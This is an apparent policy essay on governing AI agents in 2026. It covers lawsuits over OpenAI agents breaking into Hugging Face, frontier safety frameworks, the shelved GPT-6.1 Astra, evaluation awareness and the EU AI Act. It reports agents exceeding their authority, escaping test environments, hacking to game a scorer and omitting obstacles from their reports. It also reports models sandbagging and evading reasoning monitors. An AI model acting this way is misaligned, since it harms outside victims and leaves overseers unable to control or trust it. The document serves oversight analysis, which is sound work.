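The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September for allegedly breaking California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gets into a computer system or causes someone else to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST wants court orders but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

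LASST may have difficulty proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly", because OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it peaked. LASST can point to the warnings in May and June. It also alleges that on 5 July OpenAI took offline the software that the agents had misused, then restarted the tests on 7 July, a day before the main attack began. That might show that OpenAI knew its agents were escaping, though perhaps not that they would enter Hugging Face. The order LASST wants would also forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" causing unauthorised access, which would do little about agents that nobody is monitoring properly.

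LASST must also show that OpenAI injured it. Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) notes that, by LASST's own account, nobody hacked it. LASST says its injury is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the incident. A court may find that argument weak, since it would let almost any campaign group sue over whatever it campaigns against.

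Hugging Face was the obvious claimant, but it indicated that it would not take legal action. It has worked with OpenAI on the investigation and received access to OpenAI's models for its own defence. In September, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face. A company in this position may have good commercial reasons not to sue, but if it accepts co-operation instead, nobody represents the other people whom the next test might harm.

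Florida has made a much broader request. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the motion refers to the company's own calls for government action: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Uthmeier had sued OpenAI in June over the risks of ChatGPT, particularly to children. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*, the claims include deceptive practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance.

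This request would address the main weakness of a release rule, because it would apply while a company is still developing a model. But a judge would have to decide who counts as independent and what they should check, and the order would not apply to other developers. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that it wants industry-wide policies. The judge had not ruled when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

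To avoid the problem of a single defendant, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together on 12 November, seeking to halt advanced AI development. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence that AI systems get around safety controls credible, but their claims about threats to human existence speculative. Even if that is right, a court could accept the evidence and still leave such a broad halt to legislators.

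### Whether anyone is responsible for what an agent does

These cases raise an older philosophical worry. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can control and predict what it does. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that blaming them for this behaviour would be unjust, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm the machines cause.

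Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers trying to surrender, and asked who could answer for it. The programmers cannot control what the weapon learns, and they may have warned that it could attack the wrong people. The commander who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths.

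California has rejected the legal version of this argument. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on this section to argue that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' actions. Bonta takes the same view: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

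The section removes one defence, but it doesn't make a developer liable whenever an agent does damage. A plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, including knowledge where the law requires it. Matthias might add, correctly, that a legislature can decide who pays without showing that that person deserves blame. Parents, for example, sometimes pay for windows their children break.

But the break-in is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because people at OpenAI made several decisions that they can answer for. Nobody predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face to fool a scoring program, but OpenAI knew that its models were good at hacking, that it had removed protections, and that agents had already gone online without permission. A zookeeper who leaves a cage open cannot predict whom the tiger will bite, but we would still blame him for the bite. The same reasoning works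 against part of Sparrow's argument, because a commander who knows that a weapon may choose the wrong target and sends it anyway is responsible for taking that risk.

Some of the agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", a phrase that LASST quotes from the METR report. This also makes little difference. If anything, it counts against OpenAI, because a monitor that read the reasoning in real time could have raised an alarm.

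If a developer took every reasonable precaution and an agent still found a way out that no expert had thought of, a negligence claim would fail because nobody was careless, and the victim would bear the loss. The law could close this gap with strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even without fault, as many countries do for keepers of dangerous animals. Strict liability seems fair for tests with reduced safeguards, since the developer chooses the risk, gains the information and can buy insurance. The main drawback is that it might discourage some useful tests, though a test whose value does not cover the damage it causes is probably not worth running.

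Blame is harder to divide inside the company, because different people may have designed the test, chosen the monitoring, answered the June alert and set the pace of research. Holding the whole company responsible avoids having to find a single culprit, but individuals may then feel little pressure to stop a test. A developer could reduce this problem by naming one person for each dangerous test who must approve it and can stop it.

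### When a test may put outsiders at risk

Developers can reasonably reply that somebody has to test for dangerous capabilities. A company that never tested for them might release a model without knowing that it could help criminals attack a hospital. Outsiders benefit from the tests too. In this case the models found several unknown weaknesses in another company's software, which OpenAI reported so that the company could fix them.

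Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, compare powerful AI to the car in an essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They point out that society made cars safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without stopping people from driving. They are probably right that businesses will need stronger defences, because criminals will eventually have models as capable as the prototype. But this does not entitle a developer to break into those businesses in the meantime. California argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

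Medical researchers usually ask people for consent before exposing them to a risk. Developers cannot ask everyone whom an escaped agent might affect, because it could reach almost any computer connected to the internet. They would need another justification, which should at least require that they could not have learned the same thing more safely. OpenAI's response to the incident suggests that it could have, since it introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" and promised more isolated test environments. If protecting outsiders mainly means slower research, the company that profits from the research should accept the delay.

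The developer should also be able to stop a test before it harms anyone. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the training did not stop automatically, and it took people two more hours to intervene. An automatic stop would sometimes interrupt a harmless test, but that is much better than risking an attack on a stranger's computers.

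Finally, somebody other than the developer should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The 15 states want OpenAI to stop this kind of testing until it can show that it can test safely. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is right when the people at risk have no say. But OpenAI would need to know what evidence would be enough, and the state officials who made the demand are lawyers who may not be able to judge it. A small group of security experts, independent of the companies, could review the test environment, the monitoring and the rules for stopping. It would have to work quickly, because a developer that waits months for approval will be tempted to avoid the next review by calling its test something else.

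## How companies set release thresholds, and the model OpenAI held back

Two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own test results. The model was due in October 2026 in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September, saying the model fell short of its standards for safety and alignment, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer and users intend.

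Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, describes two main faults. The model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. If the kitchen-fitter asked an assistant with both faults to pay her worktop supplier, it might also cancel her next order and then report only the payment. The faults are worse together because she cannot correct a decision she does not know about.

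The model had improved in at least one way, as it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. That persistence may be part of the problem, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to get around obstacles, including limits on its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

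Jain explained the decision in public, but the press reports don't identify who made it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The conclusions may go to the company's Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Everyone in this process works for OpenAI or sits on the foundation's board.

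The decision covered only one model in the 6.1 series. On 26 October, OpenAI published a system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for another, GPT-6.1 Terra.

### What was different about GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale since September. The two scored about the same on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because it overstepped its authority, so this result is progress on that fault.

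The results on honest reporting were worse. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions, and released the model.

So part of the improvement came from the model and part from the instructions around it. This is a reasonable way to make a product safer, but the instructions protect only people who use Codex, and a business that built its own agent on the same model would need similar ones. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra rather than the shelved GPT-6.1, so it does not show by how much GPT-6.1 fell short or GPT-6.2 passed. Jain's remark that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss.

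### How a framework leads to a decision

Most large AI developers have written rules for decisions like these. Twelve of them published frontier safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account. The frameworks vary, but the usual procedure is roughly this:

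1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as hacking without human help, and sets a threshold for it.
2. It tests new models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
3. If a model has reached it, the company adds safeguards, for instance against theft or misuse.
4. Named people decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to use the model or release it.

GPT-6 Astra went through most of this procedure in about four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 18 August, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had also paused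 some of its most advanced training, and on 28 August it restarted a large run it had held back. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

By then OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of all its actions and written reasoning, and an alignment test it had to pass before staff could use it.

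In a framework like this one, reaching a threshold triggers safeguards but does not bar release. GPT-6 Astra reached the highest level of danger that OpenAI defines, and OpenAI still put it on sale. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because it had reached a new level of ability, so capability thresholds alone would probably not have stopped its release.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared

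The table compares the rules that matter most for agents in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | High: every researcher in effect gains a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: research is fully automated, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | AI speeds up progress well beyond historical rates, or could do the work of any AI research team at Google for a similar cost |
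| Autonomy | A subject for research, with no threshold | AI with wide access and enough autonomy and stealth to carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe | AI that could get round basic oversight and undermine human control |
| Internal use | Models at the Critical level need safeguards during development | A public analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier than those already analysed | A safety review before large-scale internal use of models that pass the more advanced research thresholds |
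| Who decides | Company leadership; a board committee can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body inside the company |

OpenAI's column may soon be out of date, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. In the November system card, OpenAI still tests GPT-6.2 against the High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with the European Union's AI Act and uses legal thresholds based on computing power.

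None of the three companies forbids a given level of autonomy the way Mitchell and colleagues propose. Anthropic came closer in its first policy, in 2023, which treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing and speed up preparation of stricter safeguards, but would no longer automatically require them, because the company had decided that the level of ability it first had in mind did not need them. Under the current policy, Anthropic assesses what an autonomous model could do with the access it has, which is closer to the combination of autonomy and action-space that determines how much harm an agent can cause.

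For internal use, when a check happens matters as much as what it covers. Anthropic can publish its 30-day analysis after staff have started using a model. This informs outsiders about a risk but does not prevent an accident in the first week. OpenAI's alignment test comes before internal use. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also says that it now believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and that it monitors all internal use involving tools. These rules are a direct response to the July break-in and are better suited to preventing another one than a report would be.

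In all three cases, the company that built the model decides whether it is safe enough. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but an aircraft maker cannot certify its own aircraft for passenger service.

Anthropic provides for some outside scrutiny of its risk reports, which at least 200 employees see in full. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, can request an external review of the reports and must approve the reviewers. Once a model crosses the AI research threshold, an external review is compulsory if the public version of the report leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their criticisms, including of Anthropic's conduct, but they cannot stop a release.

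### What would cross Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic considers its AI research threshold crossed if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. To meet this threshold, agents would have to run whole research programmes and choose what to study. The 46% success rate that OpenAI reported for its own agents on tasks of two to four hours would not be nearly enough.

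A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, by which Anthropic means a doubling of its rate, would also cross the threshold. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit of it, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company progressing at double speed would have to achieve that in one year.

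Anthropic would compare the new rate both with the rate it would have expected without much help from AI and with the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

METR estimated that progress at Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is very close to the threshold. The estimate doesn't settle whether the threshold was crossed, because METR's plausible range was wide, it compared progress with the previous year rather than the fastest earlier period, and somebody would still have to judge how much of the change came from AI. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up its own development, so the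 evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic holds most of that evidence and also makes the judgement.

Anthropic changed the threshold in July to address another case, in which AI makes research dramatically faster but something else, such as a shortage of good ideas, slows it down, so overall progress stays the same. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, which makes sense because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But before the threshold applied, the company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers, which would create opportunities for sabotage. The separate threshold for sabotage would have to deal with that risk.

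### The proposal for a limit that companies share

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed common limits for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people, and want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future.

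That is much closer to the Statement on Superintelligence than one might expect from the heads of OpenAI. The main difference is that their limits would rise as safeguards improved, without a separate requirement for public support, although they write that society must ultimately decide how far AI should go.

To measure AI's progress towards a limit, they suggest perplexity, used alongside other tests. The idea came from their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who set it out eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

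perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N )

If the model gives each correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, meaning it is as uncertain as if it had four equally likely words to choose from. It would also score 4 on a two-word text if it gave one word a probability of one half and the other one eighth, because the formula uses a geometric average. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

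Pachocki reports each model's loss, the natural logarithm of its perplexity, on OpenAI's own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (2.5), and the model that began to solve famous open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76 (2.1). These small drops in loss came with enormous changes in what the models could do.

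Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki treats this as a reason to use perplexity, because tests for particular dangers cover only those that somebody has thought of. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it. His example of such a requirement is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and may work less well as models improve.

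International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Perplexity also has no natural connection to how far AI exceeds people, which the proposal aims to limit. A loss of 0.70 does not correspond to being any number of times cleverer than a person, so somebody would have to decide where to set the limit by some other means.

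### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, welcomed the idea of shared measures, and argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

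| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan found the same pattern in three Anthropic models, whose scores rose from 130 to 140 while their loss barely changed.

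Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, and Kaplan's figures show how much it misses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly notes from OpenAI's graph that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has improved quickly again. A limit on loss would therefore restrain developers much more today than it would have in 2024, though it would miss any future progress made outside pretraining.

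Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from another Chinese news site, explains that a company could easily adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Loss is also hard to compare between honest companies, because each uses its own test data and way of dividing text into tokens.

The remaining objection, and the most serious for agents, is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries more risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI found a similar problem in its own training after the Hugging Face break-in. A limit that pushed developers towards this training could make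 agents more dangerous at the same level of perplexity.

Kaplan would also measure how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests auditors who work inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Altman and Brockman also want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan's list is the better measure of risk, but most of its items require considerable judgement and access to a rival's finished models, whereas perplexity is a single number that every developer already tracks. A workable agreement might use loss as an early warning that brings in the outside auditors, and use the fuller tests to decide whether to continue. Limits based on computing power alone look even worse than limits on loss, because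 Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less.

### Companies can change their own thresholds

A company that writes its own rules can change them when they become inconvenient. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in its general form when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

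The timing of Anthropic's policy changes invites suspicion. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It replaced the policy two weeks later, then reworded the research threshold in April and again in July.

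Anthropic (2026) gave a reasonable defense of the rewrite, presenting it as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The board must approve every change, and the company publishes a log of them. Anthropic wrote the first version in 2023, before anyone had much experience with such rules, and some of it was bad. For example, the requirement to run full evaluations every three months made staff test often at the expense of testing well. The April rewording also removed an ambiguity between doubling the rate of progress and doubling researchers' productivity, which are very different.

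Both descriptions are accurate, and outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat when the company decides which it is. Applying any weaker rule only to models whose training begins after the change would partly solve this. The company could still learn from its mistakes, but it could not loosen a rule to release a model it had already built.

### Competition and restraint

Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for the February change. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company's safety policy now includes this argument for staying at the frontier, which Bengio finds self-serving.

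Under the policy, if Anthropic had a clear lead with a model past the AI research threshold, it would delay until it had a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained. If all its competitors near that level had strong safety measures, it would delay until it matched them. But the most likely situation is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and the policy leaves Anthropic free to go ahead in that case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. When it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, which is a sensible check because that argument is very convenient for Anthropic.

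OpenAI complains of the same pressure. Altman and Brockman write that in September their company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards. The business news site PYMNTS summed up the worry in its headline about an earlier pause, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

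Still, the events of 2026 show that companies can exercise restraint despite competition. OpenAI's customers got GPT-6.2 Astra two to seven weeks later than they would have had GPT-6.1, a short wait for a model that is better at staying within its authority. Anthropic has gone further by delaying training. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work. Smaller experiments continue, so the company will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

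The companies chose these pauses, which lasted weeks. Nobody knows whether either would accept a year's pause while a rival caught up. Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough: "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law." He wants companies to assess the risks before they train a model and before they use it internally, and he wants a regulator with the power to ban a release. OpenAI also supports international standards for when development should slow or stop, and says it will build a voluntary version with other developers even without government support. A voluntary standard would not bind a company that refused to join, but it is worth having in the meantime because each company would at least know what the others are doing.

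### When a model recognises the test

Every framework depends on tests, and a test is less informative if the model recognises it as one. Suppose testers run 1,000 tests of whether an agent stays within its authority. The model recognises 800 of them as tests and passes them all. In the other 200, it exceeds its authority ten times. The testers would report a failure rate of 1%, but the rate when the model does not detect a test is 5%. Its score would improve as it learned to recognise more tests, even if its conduct in real work stayed the same.

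This is a practical problem for models now on sale. Mowshowitz quotes the GPT-6.2 system card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without its monitors detecting it. A model that can hide an ability could score below a capability threshold that it has actually passed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors, so they show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do.

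Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, Britain's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated hacking exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unauthorised attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes concluded that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless. That reasoning was partly correct if the model had realised that the targets were fake. The institute acknowledged that awareness of the simulation might have influenced the results, but it still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. That seems right, because an agent that ignores a limit whenever it believes nothing is at stake will sometimes be mistaken.

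OpenAI, by contrast, found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, the new model also set off about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour. Both sets of results could be correct, because the institute tested hacking without OpenAI's usual safeguards, while the simulation covered ordinary office work, where a model has less reason to attack anything. But a company that looked only at the average over ordinary work would have missed the behaviour that matters most in a case like the Hugging Face break-in.

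Simulations built from real work are one of the better answers to the problem because they contain fewer clues that they are tests. However, real work seldom includes the temptations that testers most want to study. OpenAI also relies less on tests before release and more on several layers of protection afterwards. It now monitors all customer and staff use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and it tries to improve its monitors as the models change. Kaplan is also fairly hopeful that independent monitoring models can keep up, at least in catching specific misconduct such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation.

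Monitoring after release helps only if the developer can act on what it finds. OpenAI can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, so it can tolerate being somewhat wrong about a test result. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take it back, so it should need much stronger evidence before release than a good score on tests the model may have recognised as tests.

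## The European Union's AI Act applied to agents

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets binding requirements for companies that sell AI in the European Union. Many depend on what people use an AI system for, and others apply to very powerful models. The Act has no separate category for agents.

### How the Act covers agents

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, two of the Act's existing definitions are enough to cover agents. An agent is usually an "AI system", which roughly means software that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect the world. It also usually contains a "general-purpose AI model", which can do many different tasks competently. The Commission, the EU's executive, calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary".

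Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent built on another company's model comes under two sets of rules. The company that trained the model is responsible for the model, and the company that turned it into an agent, called the "provider" of the system in the Act, for the system. A business that uses the agent is a "deployer" and has some duties of its own.

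Some rules apply whatever the agent is for. The Act bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since 2 August 2026, providers must also ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. If the kitchen firm were in Dublin, the assistant's provider would have to ensure that a supplier who wrote to the firm knew an AI was answering.

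The Act's *Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts AI systems with free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. It also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers. The owner of MJ Rathbun, the OpenClaw agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, might have qualified for the personal-use exemption, so the Act would probably have done little to protect Shambaugh.

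### High-risk uses

The strictest rules for AI systems apply to high-risk uses, most of which are in a list called Annex III. The list covers:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- access to essential services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the courts and democratic processes

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make the system accurate, robust, secure and open to human oversight. It must also check that the system conforms to the Act before selling it. Outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems, so the provider checks its own work for everything else on the list, much as AI companies do under their safety frameworks. But under the Act, a regulator can later examine the paperwork and fine a company that got it wrong.

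In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement does not affect the classification, because it changes neither the purpose of a system nor the area where people use it. A provider therefore cannot take a recruitment agent out of the high-risk class by adding an approval checkpoint. The agent would be high-risk whether its user approves every step or only reads the logs, which are different levels on the Knight scale. The guidelines also treat linked agents as one system if their combined purpose is high-risk, which stops a provider from avoiding the rules by splitting the work among them.

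A provider can claim that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk because it only does a minor task, such as a narrow clerical job. The provider must still register the system in an EU database, a requirement that the Act's 2026 amendments kept, according to CMS's *EU AI Act Developments* (2026). This exception does not cover systems that profile people.

### The same agent, first scheduling meetings and then screening applicants

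Suppose the kitchen-fitter in Dublin uses her assistant to arrange visits to customers. Nannini and colleagues' table of common agents places sales agents that schedule meetings under only the AI Act's transparency rules, though data protection law also applies.

She then advertises for a new fitter and gets sixty applications. She tells the assistant to read them, pick the best five and book the interviews. The model, the tools and the level of autonomy have not changed, but Annex III lists selecting job applicants as high-risk, so the assistant is now doing high-risk work.

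Who has to comply is harder to determine, because under the draft guidelines it depends on the system's intended purpose. If the provider sold the assistant for recruitment, the provider must comply. But if the provider sold it as a general office assistant and ruled out recruitment in the instructions, Article 25 of the Act treats whoever gives the system its new high-risk purpose as the provider. The owner of an eight-person firm who used it for recruitment would then be responsible for the technical documentation and safety checks of software she cannot inspect.

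She is unlikely to know this, and could not do the work even if she did. The company that sells the assistant is much better placed to act. It could stop the assistant from ranking applicants, or sell a separate version that meets the rules for recruitment.

The example also shows that a threshold based on use can miss agents whose actions could do harm. An assistant that pays invoices can send £9,000 to a thief, yet in Nannini and colleagues' table a finance agent becomes high-risk only if it judges whether people are creditworthy. They also list only transparency duties under the Act for coding agents, although a coding agent with broad permissions can bring down a company's systems. Annex III mainly protects people from decisions about their lives, such as whether they get a job or a loan, and was not designed to limit what an agent can do.

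Still, there are good reasons to set a threshold this way. The Act protects job applicants, third parties who never chose the agent, without anyone having to measure how capable the agent is. The threshold also does not become outdated whenever models improve. The list can become outdated, but the European Commission (2025) reviews it every year.

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Providers have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

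- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button, or something similar, that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve an AI system's decisions before they take effect. A recruitment agent could therefore reject applicants by itself without breaking Article 14, as long as somebody could monitor it and step in. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

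A person may step in too late, because nobody can unsend a rejection. If the kitchen-fitter pressed the stop button halfway through, some applicants would already have been rejected and others would have heard nothing. A better design would hold the rejections in a queue until she released them, but this would help only if she read them first.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act also regulates the models inside agents, most strictly those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

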